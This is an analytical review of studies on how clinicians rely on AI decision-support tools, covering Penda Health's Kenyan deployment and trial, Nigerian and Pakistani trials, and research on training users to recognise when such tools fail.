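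Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool had a significantly greater effect once the coaching began, but their numbers are weaker evidence than that suggests. The intervals for the two periods overlap in every row. Overlap alone doesn't show whether the effect changed, but the intervals allow a rough test. If the tool's true effect had been the same in both periods, differences at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time for history-taking, 7% for treatment, 18% for diagnosis and 62% for investigations. One result at 4% among four comparisons is not strong evidence. The test also treats all visits as independent, although visits to the same clinician resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. Still, three of the four differences are in the same direction.

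The alerts show a clearer change. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red alert unresolved. That share stayed at about 40% for clinicians without the tool and fell to 20% for clinicians with it. Nearly all of the fall came after the first month, when Penda noticed that clinicians with the tool, despite their initial training, left only slightly fewer alerts unresolved than colleagues who couldn't see the alerts.

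The improvement was uneven. Among clinicians with the tool, those near the top of the ranking (the 10th percentile) went from leaving a red alert unresolved in 20% of visits to none. Those at the 90th percentile, who ignored alerts most often, got worse again towards the end of the coaching. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had disengaged altogether. If so, weekly coaching and a low rank did little for the people they were mainly meant to reach.

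Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first comment in any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Penda's changes to the alert thresholds can't explain the gap if the same rules produced the hidden alerts. The clinicians had evidently learned from the tool either to practise better medicine or to write notes that don't set off alerts. Nobody measured whether they had also learned where the tool goes wrong, which is a different skill.

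### Coaching, time or better software

Comparing the two groups rules out explanations that would affect both, such as a change in season or patient mix. But several things changed at around the same time for clinicians with the tool, and the comparison can't show which of them made the difference.

By March these clinicians had another month of experience and better software. During the induction period, Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that responses often arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also adjusted the prompt so that the model stopped recommending tests the clinics didn't offer. Clinicians gave a thumbs down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks.

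Early in the induction period, red alerts did not appear reliably. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a second check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. An unresolved alert from those weeks may therefore reflect a software fault rather than the clinician's distrust of the tool.

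The coaching also changed when some clinicians wrote their notes. They had been writing them after the patient had gone to collect medicines, when it was too late to act on an alert. Coaches taught them to write during the visit. This could raise the response to alerts without changing anyone's opinion of the tool.

Penda could have measured the effect of coaching separately by coaching only a random half of the AI group. Without that comparison, the fairest conclusion is that coaching, rankings, repairs and extra time worked together, and that one month of training and access to unreliable software did not work. The results don't show what a month with well-functioning software would have achieved by itself.

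### A target that rewards compliance

Penda managed its staff by the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert. This measure helps identify clinicians who never read the alerts. As a target, however, it rewards agreement with the tool even when the tool is wrong, because a clinician can reach 0% only by clearing every red alert.

Penda had reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good, but the physicians who read the records often saw no error where an alert remained. When the final comment on treatment was red, they found a treatment error in 68% of visits. For diagnosis the figure was 46%, so they saw nothing seriously wrong with the diagnosis in more than half of those visits. Some clinicians who left an alert unresolved were probably right to do so. One complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting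 and couldn't keep medicine down. Leaving those alerts unresolved would have lowered that clinician's ranking.

For investigations, physicians found errors in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of visits left in green, so the colour did not appear to distinguish visits with errors from those without. Investigations were also the only category in which the tool's measured benefit did not grow after the coaching began. That would make sense if clinicians were acting on more unhelpful alerts, but few visits ended in red for investigations, so it could be a coincidence.

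The target also leaves out errors that the model misses. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of the visits where the final comment on diagnosis was green, and a treatment error in 34% of those where the comment on treatment was green. Clinicians who read the green tick as an all-clear will make omission errors without hurting their ranking.

The coaching also emphasized the tool's successes. Peer champions and managers did discuss its limitations. But Korom and colleagues describe teaching sessions in which clinical leaders presented real cases where a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. They describe no similar sessions on alerts that were wrong, and such sessions would have shown staff when to overrule the tool.

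There are also reasons to doubt the error figures. The physicians saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), which can make the same care look better. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly above chance (between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and the writing, and selected the physicians. However, the physicians did not know which group they were rating, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have influenced their ratings, and the researchers published their analysis code.

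The extra care also made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of the patients reached in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether patients did better

Four days after that evaluation ended, a separate randomized trial of a nearly identical tool began at Penda's clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The patients saw 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had the tool. This time the researchers added no incentives to use it, so the trial comes closer to showing what clinicians do without outside pressure.

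The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The confidence interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

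The raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted figure favours the tool, probably because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where the AI group saw more patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

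Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A small benefit remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also assessed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and for the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. The University of Birmingham's headline, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, presumably rests on this result. But clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the panel was partly grading GPT-4o's writing. The groups did not differ significantly in correct use of antibiotics for patients with fever, which is harder to improve by wording.

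The trial was more independent of OpenAI than the 2025 study. The Gates Foundation paid for it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

### Which alerts clinicians followed

The trial also directly examined whether clinicians follow good advice more than bad, which is rare in a real deployment. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts, judged the advice in each, and recorded whether the clinician had followed it. The counts below come from the trial's flow diagram.

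| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |

The advice was at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, or about 92%. Clinicians fully followed 20% of this good advice and 21% of the advice that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (9 of 42 alerts). However, they ignored 40% of the bad alerts and only 22% of the good ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, although 42 bad alerts are too few to measure it precisely.

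The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The clinician had followed the advice partly in 487 of these, not at all in 214, and fully in 15. Under-reliance was therefore a far more common problem than over-reliance.

The panel may have been too strict about partial compliance. A single alert can contain several recommendations, such as stopping a drug, ordering a test and teaching a parent the signs of dehydration. A clinician who stops the drug but skips a test the patient doesn't need has followed the alert only partly. The panel also worked only from records, so it could not know about reasons the clinician didn't write down.

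These numbers partly support Penda's target. If clinicians had fully followed all 1,000 alerts, they would have fully adopted 738 more pieces of good advice and 33 more of bad advice. When a tool is right this often and staff ignore it this much, pushing them to comply will probably help on balance, depending on how much harm the bad advice does. Clinicians would still be unable to spot the 42 alerts they should reject.

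The trial can't show whether the earlier coaching had a lasting effect. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the share of visits left in red or separate clinicians who had used the tool earlier in the year from those who were new to it. Either result would have directly tested premise 5, that the gain from a transition period lasts.

### Advice and selection in two Nigerian clinics

A study in Kano, Nigeria, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the ideal measurement of reliance because it recorded what health workers thought before they saw the advice. At two clinics, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a large language model, and could then revise it. A physician at the clinic next examined and treated the patient, and later rated both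 versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The ratings cover 491 of the patients because an error in the record system initially spoiled the random order of the two plans.

After reading the comments, the workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. They overwhelmingly called the feedback helpful. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

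Changes in laboratory testing were also mixed. After reading the model's comments, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

This divergence matters for the Kenyan results because both the error rates in the 2025 study and the panel's ratings in the trial came from people reading notes. Reviewers can judge whether a plan fits the notes, but neither they nor the language model can detect a symptom the clinician overlooked. The Kenyan improvements may be real, but the Nigerian study suggests that reviews of records can overstate them.

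Abaluck and colleagues found that workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, which averaged 3.75 per patient. Workers were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The researchers had trained them to treat the feedback as potentially flawed and to adopt only what they agreed with, but this general warning did not make them good at choosing which recommendations to follow.

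The task was hard for the workers, who said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. Each of them saw only 25 to 40 patients in the study. Trusting the model more would not obviously have helped them, because its recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it.

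## Hands-on practice with the tool and its errors

A general warning, like the one the health workers in Kano received, doesn't tell users what an error looks like. Practice might, because a trainer can show users the tool's errors before any patient depends on them. What users can learn depends on the kind of practice:

- **Free exploration:** users try the tool on real or invented cases, and nobody tells them when it is wrong. They can learn how to operate it, what its output looks like and how often it agrees with them.
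- **Practice with known answers:** the trainer picks past cases with an established outcome and tells users after each one whether they and the tool were right. Users no longer overlook errors, but in a short session with an accurate tool they may still not meet any.
- **Failure practice:** the trainer deliberately includes cases that the tool gets wrong, so that every user sees several errors and can start to look for a pattern.

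Practicing with the tool's failures could also mislead users. If the tool is wrong in half of the practice cases, users may expect it to be wrong that often at work, so the trainer has to tell them the real error rate. The order of the cases probably matters too, because people give extra weight to recent outcomes. A session that ends with several failures in a row could leave users too wary.

### Exploring without answers

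Free exploration is the easiest kind of practice to arrange. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed five psychologists who screen people applying for therapy at a public online clinic in Denmark. During the interviews, the psychologists tried out a new tool that uses applicants' questionnaires to predict which of four conditions the clinic should treat: depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. They explored its predictions and explanations for four fictional patients, but had no figures on its accuracy.

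Participants' trust grew when the tool agreed with them. "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me", one said, but added that they might both be wrong. Agreement was particularly weak evidence of accuracy because the developers had trained the tool on treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic. If those psychologists tend to overlook something, the tool probably does too.

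Four patients are also too few to reveal much about the tool's errors. When the developers tested the tool on past patients, its accuracy averaged 79% across the four conditions. If the fictional patients had been a random sample, a tool this accurate would have got all four right about 39% of the time.

The psychologists did learn something about their own mistakes. One fictional patient feared bridges and heights but scored low on all the questionnaires the psychologists usually rely on. The tool predicted a specific phobia and pointed to the patient's statement that he had a phobia, which several psychologists had missed. This showed them one kind of case where the tool could help, but they had no comparable way to find out where it would mislead them.

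Once participants had some experience with the tool, disagreeing with it did little to reduce their trust. One psychologist said that doubting a prediction about a specific phobia didn't make them trust the tool less. This may have been sensible, since nobody had told participants whether they or the tool was right. But users who explain away disagreements won't learn from the cases where the tool is wrong. Kelly and colleagues also warn that early agreement with a tool may encourage confirmation bias.

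Health professionals want to try tools out. In *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) showed 12 health professionals and 4 students a tutorial about a tool that assesses how well stroke patients move during rehabilitation exercises. Participants wanted to try the tool as well as see performance figures, and they compared this to how they come to trust colleagues over time. They also wanted to use the trials to give feedback and adjust the tool. The study relied on interviews and did not compare trained and untrained users, so it provides evidence of demand for practice but not of its effect.

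### Asking doctors to judge the tool

In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) tested whether doctors' trust in an AI tool could be calibrated by having them consider, in each case, whether the tool is right. The participants were 20 physicians at a Japanese university hospital. Each physician read 20 written cases and had three minutes per case to name up to three possible diagnoses. Each case came with a list of ten diagnoses from AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet in the waiting room. The researchers chose the cases so that the list contained the correct diagnosis in half of them.

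For each case, ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. Sakamoto and colleagues call this question "trust calibration". The physicians received no feedback and had no information about the tool's accuracy, so this was not practice with known answers.

Answering the question did not improve physicians' diagnoses. Those who answered it got 41.5% right, compared with 46% in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so a large benefit is unlikely. However, ten physicians per group is a very small sample.

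The answers also show how the physicians misjudged the tool:

| | Physician said the diagnosis was on the list | Physician said it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis was on the list (100 answers) | 87 | 13 |
| Diagnosis was not on the list (100 answers) | 64 | 36 |

They were right 61.5% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% they would have scored by always saying yes. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, they noticed about a third of the time. Afterwards, these physicians typically put the list's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the control group. The true figure for these cases was 50%. That difference between the groups could also be chance, but there is no sign that the question made anyone more cautious.

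Physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the list correctly and 20.8% when they had misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that more accurate calibration could improve diagnosis. Their analysis adjusted for how common and how typical each disease was, but not for whether the list included the correct diagnosis. Most of the correct judgements (87 of 123) came from cases where it did, and doctors are more likely to name the correct diagnosis when they can see it on a list, so the association might exist even if calibration had no effect on diagnosis.

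### Practice with missed alarms

The clearest test of practice with an aid's failures comes from the Berlin laboratory where students supervised a simulated spacecraft with the help of a diagnostic aid. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared students who experienced the aid's failures during training with students who were only told that it might fail. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who didn't follow the instructions.

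As in the laboratory's experiment with 88 students, participants first learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers told them to check the automated aid. In this experiment, both the aid's alarm and its diagnoses could fail. The aid then handled all ten training faults correctly for one group but raised no alarm for two of the ten in the other group. The researchers had the students record every fault they noticed and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit so that nobody could overlook the failures.

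The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid worked for the first nine, missed the tenth, worked for two more, missed the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. Students also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared, so they couldn't give the aid their full attention.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
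|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before an alarm (faults 1 to 9) | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% overall | No significant difference |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 74% overall | Almost the same rate |

The missed alarms in training made students less complacent about the alarm. They monitored the system more closely while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them made the omission error of overlooking the first real miss. The training did not make them check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or protect them from the commission error at the end.

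By the second missed alarm, the group that had only heard a warning did almost as well as the group that had practised with failures. One real failure seems to have taught the first group what training had taught the second. The benefit of failure practice here was that people met their first failure during training. A first failure outside training harms no one in a spacecraft simulation, but in a hospital it could leave a patient's tumour undetected.

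Both groups had seen the aid miss two faults in the test before it gave the wrong diagnosis. Most students accepted the diagnosis anyway. About 80% of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, while the rest had opened them all. Students who caught the error had checked more thoroughly from the start, opening 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who later followed the wrong diagnosis.

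Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, first presented in 2006, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had seen these errors later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning. But they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both experiments, training with one type of failure made students more careful about that type and had no detectable effect on the other.

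Each group had only about a dozen students, so the experiment with missed alarms could have failed to detect a moderate effect on how carefully students checked diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues also acknowledge that the 2006 finding about monitoring was exploratory. But the two experiments support each other because they show the same pattern with opposite types of failure.

A mammography tool can miss a tumour, mark healthy tissue, or rate a dangerous lump as harmless. Radiologists who practise only on false marks may learn to dismiss marks more readily without looking more carefully at unmarked scans. At Penda, sessions about wrong red alerts might similarly have done little to make clinicians question a green tick. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function of a tool and the ways each can fail.

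The researchers also consider this specific effect desirable, since someone who has seen only the alarm fail has no particular reason to distrust the diagnosis. The students calibrated their trust by function, which is coarser than calibrating it by type of case. They learned that the alarm could miss faults, but the researchers did not test whether the students could predict which faults it would miss. Clinician C had learned to calibrate by type of case, trusting the tool except with young children.

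The error rates probably won't carry over to other settings. In the laboratory's later experiment with 88 students, 11 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with roughly 17 of the 23 here. If results differ this much between similar simulations, a hospital would have to measure its own staff's error rates.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

Two years after this experiment, Manzey co-wrote a review with Raja Parasuraman that seems to contradict it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also concludes that complacency "cannot be overcome with simple practice".

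Most of the conflict disappears once we distinguish preventing a bias from reducing it. Failure practice lowered the share of students who overlooked the first missed alarm from 80% to 18%, but their vulnerability to wrong diagnoses barely changed. Failure practice therefore won't eliminate automation bias, but an employer who takes the review to mean that training is useless will give up a real benefit.

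The experiment supports the review's conclusion about instructions. Every student had heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it, but most of those who had heard only this warning overlooked the aid's first miss. "Simple practice" presumably means time spent using a system, and the Berlin students whose aid worked perfectly had plenty of that. Practice that includes failures is different because it gives users a reason to change how they work.

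Disagreement remains about how much any training can help. The review attributes complacency largely to attention, and finds that it occurs when people have to divide their attention between the automated system and other tasks. If that is right, a nurse who knows exactly how a sepsis alarm fails may still not check on a quiet patient while three others need her. Practice with the alarm's failures can teach her that checking is worthwhile, but her employer also has to give her time to check.

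The experiment lasted only two days, and students took the test after the training on the second day, so the experiment can't show whether they would still have monitored the system closely after a month of correct alarms. The evidence supports failure practice only as a way to reduce particular errors soon after training.

### Teaching where the tool fails

Users who see some of an AI's errors may not find the pattern in them. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), crowdworkers answered questions about text passages with help from an AI. They practised on selected examples, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it. About half correctly identified where the AI failed, and these workers performed better afterwards. The lesson may have helped them, but they may also have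 been more careful or skilled to begin with.

The researchers then tried to find the patterns automatically and teach them directly. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, describe a method that works as follows:

1. **Collect decisions.** For a set of cases with known answers, record what people decide alone, what the AI decides, and whether people choose to use the AI's answer when they can see it.
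2. **Work out who should decide.** Label a case "use the AI" if the AI is right and the person wrong, and otherwise "ignore the AI".
3. **Place similar cases together.** Software turns each case into a list of numbers so that similar cases lie close to one another, as if on a map with many dimensions.
4. **Search for regions.** An algorithm looks for neighbourhoods on this map where people's present habits cost them the most correct answers.
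5. **Describe each region.** A language model compares examples from inside and outside the region and writes a short description of what sets it apart.
6. **Teach the rule.** Users practise on a case from the region, receive feedback, and then see the description and the advice to use or ignore the AI.

In the fourth step, the algorithm calculates the gain from teaching a rule:

gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule

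Suppose a region contains 200 photographs of empty roads at night. The AI gets 176 right, but people get 150 right because they tend to ignore it. With a rule to use the AI on such photographs, they would get 26 more right. This corrects under-reliance, and a rule to ignore the AI in another region could correct over-reliance. The algorithm also requires each region to be neither too small nor too large, and the same decision to be right for most of its cases. If a tool's errors are random, there may be no such regions.

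The language model's first description of a region is often too broad, so the software finds two counterexamples, a case outside the region that fits the description well and a case inside that fits it badly. It adds both to the examples and prompts the model for a new description. For one region, the first version described highways at night in various kinds of weather. After two revisions, it specified that the highways were uncongested, which distinguished the region's pictures from similar ones elsewhere.

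During teaching, users also see how accurate people and the AI are in the region and can look through more examples. At the end they repeat every lesson in which they gave a wrong answer.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In one, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with advice from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers recruited the participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and did not select them for medical training, so the results are not evidence about healthcare workers.

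All participants received a card with basic information about the AI and its accuracy. One group had no further help, while the others had lessons, live recommendations to use or ignore the AI, or both. The traffic-light task had another group, which practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different algorithm but saw no descriptions or rules. Each of these groups in that task had 50 people.

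| Condition | Traffic lights: correct answers | Clicked "use AI" | Quiz questions: correct answers | Clicked "use AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| People alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| People with AI, card only | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| With lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| With practice and feedback, no rules | 80.4% | 24.4% | Not tested | – |
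| With live recommendations only | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
| With lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |

The lessons raised accuracy in the traffic-light task by 5.4 percentage points over the card alone, a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. People who took the lessons also did better on average than the AI alone or people alone, which is what Schemmer and colleagues require for appropriate reliance. They took 5.9 seconds per picture, compared with 7.8 for those with only the card.

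Whether the rules themselves made the difference is less clear. Mozannar and colleagues point out that practice and feedback without rules did not produce a significant improvement. But that group scored only 2.2 points lower than the group with lessons, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The two groups also practised on differently chosen examples. Ordinary practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

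The researchers also tested whether the algorithm could recover regions they had built into simulated data. It recovered them poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Lessons could be useful even if they describe only roughly where the AI is better, but a hospital should have experts check the descriptions before teaching them to staff.

The card gave participants little useful information in the traffic-light task because it listed the AI's accuracy by the number of traffic lights in a picture (none, one to four, or more than five). A participant who knew a picture's category would already have had the answer. Lessons might have shown a smaller gain over a card with more usable categories.

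The lessons made no difference in the quiz, although the researchers had deliberately included subjects in which GPT-3.5 was unusually strong or weak. They suggest that participants needed less help because the AI was much better than they were and often expressed uncertainty in its explanations. People with only the card already did slightly better than the AI alone. Live recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy by about 5 points, which was not significant after correction, and added 6 seconds per question.

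In the traffic-light results, people who received live recommendations as well as the lessons clicked "use AI" more often (in 66.5% of cases) but scored lower than people who had only the lessons. Clicks are an imperfect measure of reliance, since participants could also follow the AI by choosing the same answer themselves. Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often people followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, so we can't tell which of the two skills the lessons improved.

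A hospital that runs a tool in shadow mode could collect much of the data this method needs, because it would have doctors' unaided decisions and the tool's hidden output for the same patients. The hospital would also need a reliable record of which were correct, and a trial period in which doctors see the output, so that it can learn when they follow it. This is feasible for common decisions, but there may be too few cases of a rare disease to find a pattern or teach it.

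### A proposal for clinicians

Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, proposes a form of onboarding that combines several of these ideas. This onboarding is part of BRACE (Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement), a broader conceptual framework for how clinicians and AI tools should work together. Greengrass says that several of BRACE's central claims still need testing.

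Clinicians would first work through a set of difficult cases without the tool. They would receive the evidence for each case in stages, revising their estimate of how likely a diagnosis is and their level of confidence as they went. They would then work through a comparable set with the tool. Some of its outputs would be accurate, some misleading, and some based on incomplete information, such as a patient record without the findings of a physical examination. Clinicians would see that a fluent answer can go beyond the tool's evidence.

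The first set gives each clinician an unaided baseline. BRACE also invites clinicians to record their own provisional diagnosis before the tool shows its suggestions. With these first answers, a hospital could use the practice session to measure how often clinicians correctly switch to the tool's answer and how often they hold firm. Greengrass acknowledges that answering first may also affect how clinicians think.

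Under the proposal, managers could not see individual results, and nobody could use them for appraisal or discipline. Greengrass argues that clinicians would otherwise hide the doubts the practice is meant to address. Ranking clinicians, as Penda did, may put more pressure on staff to use a tool, but it gives them a reason to avoid looking unsure.

The Berlin experiments suggest that a hospital adopting the design should have clinicians practise with cases in which the tool gives no warning of a serious problem, as well as cases in which its diagnosis is wrong. Comparing a clinician's results on the two sets would not show whether the practice worked, because people may do better on the second set simply from having done the first, and the tool itself may raise their scores.

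A fair test would randomly assign clinicians either to practice with the tool's errors or to the same number of hours of free exploration. Both groups would then work on new cases that include correct advice, wrong advice and missed problems, soon after training and again some months later. If practice with errors improves calibration, clinicians who had it should reject more of the wrong advice and catch more of the missed problems than the other group, while following at least as much of the correct advice. If they reject more of both the correct and the wrong advice, the practice has only made them warier.

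## General AI training for doctors and other professionals

To prepare practice with a tool's own errors, somebody has to find cases where that tool fails. An employer can instead send staff on a general AI course, which typically covers what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to check the answers. The same course can serve every department, and staff can take it before the employer has chosen a tool. But staff still have to work out for themselves where a particular tool goes wrong.

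To test whether a general AI course improves how people rely on AI, researchers would have to compare people who have taken it with similar people who have not. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at Lahore University of Management Sciences, and his colleagues have run three randomized trials with doctors in Pakistan, but all the doctors had already taken a course, so the trials don't make this comparison.

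| Doctors | What all of them had | What differed between the two groups | Difference in score, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | At least 10 hours of training | ChatGPT-4o, or no LLM | 27.5 higher with ChatGPT (22.8 to 32.2) |
| 44 | 20 hours of training and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o | Errors inserted in the advice for three of six cases, or none inserted | 14.0 lower with the errors (8.3 to 19.7) |
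| 72 | At least 10 hours of training and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases | An accuracy figure and a colour-coded warning, or neither | 7.6 higher with the warning (1.4 to 13.9) |

In each trial, doctors had about 75 minutes for up to six written cases, and graders scored their reasoning as a percentage. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025), the registration of the trial with 44 doctors, doctors earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. A doctor who picked the right diagnosis but wrote little could therefore still score poorly.

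### Trained doctors with and without ChatGPT

The trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The doctors' training had to include hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating the model's answers, according to *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration. The researchers then gave half of the doctors access to ChatGPT alongside their usual reference sources. Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with ChatGPT scored 71.4% on average and those without it scored 42.6%. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

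This large gain is the effect of having ChatGPT among doctors who had all taken an AI-literacy course. In the talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi credits the gain to the training, but both groups were trained, so training can't explain the difference between them.

A comparison with an American trial might seem to show the effect of the course. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases with or without GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). As the review *Augmentation or erosion* points out, this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues suggested that ineffective prompting may have been one reason for the small gain, though they did not test this. A course could plausibly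 improve doctors' prompting.

A simpler explanation may be that the Pakistani doctors had far more room to improve. Most of the contrast between the trials comes from the doctors without an LLM, who scored 43% in Pakistan and 74% in the United States. Doctors with one did about equally well, at 71% and 76%. The trials also used different models and took place in different health systems, so it is unclear how much the training contributed, if anything.

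ChatGPT alone scored 11.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5) than doctors who could consult it and had received at least ten hours of AI training. By this measure the doctors relied on it too little, since they would have done better by submitting its answers. They may have rejected correct suggestions. Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, which rewarded listing findings for and against each diagnosis. An LLM can do this in seconds, but a doctor with five more cases to read may not take the time.

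### Trained doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a harder test from the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They could choose whether to open ChatGPT's advice on each case. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, also titled *Trust or Verify*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

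Doctors whose advice contained the errors scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. They also chose the right diagnosis less often (76.1% against 90.5%). Both differences were larger after adjustment, at 14.0 and 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had errors in the advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The errors can't have misled the rest, so the loss was probably larger among participants who consulted it.

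Twenty hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong advice. The trial shows less clearly how much the wrong advice hurt their performance, because the comparison group also received advice, but without inserted errors. Qazi's talk abstract describes the 14-point loss as relative to doctors working unassisted, but the trial had no such group.

The choice of comparison matters because a doctor who receives wrong advice misses the help that correct advice would have given, and may also reach a worse answer than they would have alone. Only the second effect is over-reliance. The doctors' average score on the flawed cases was probably around 60%, assuming all six cases were about equally hard. If they would also have scored 60% without ChatGPT, the errors only deprived them of help, but if they would have scored 80%, the errors lowered their score by 20 points.

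This trial had no unassisted group, so it did not test whether even flawed advice was better than none. Unassisted doctors in the earlier trial scored only 43%, which might suggest that it was, but they were different doctors and may have seen different cases.

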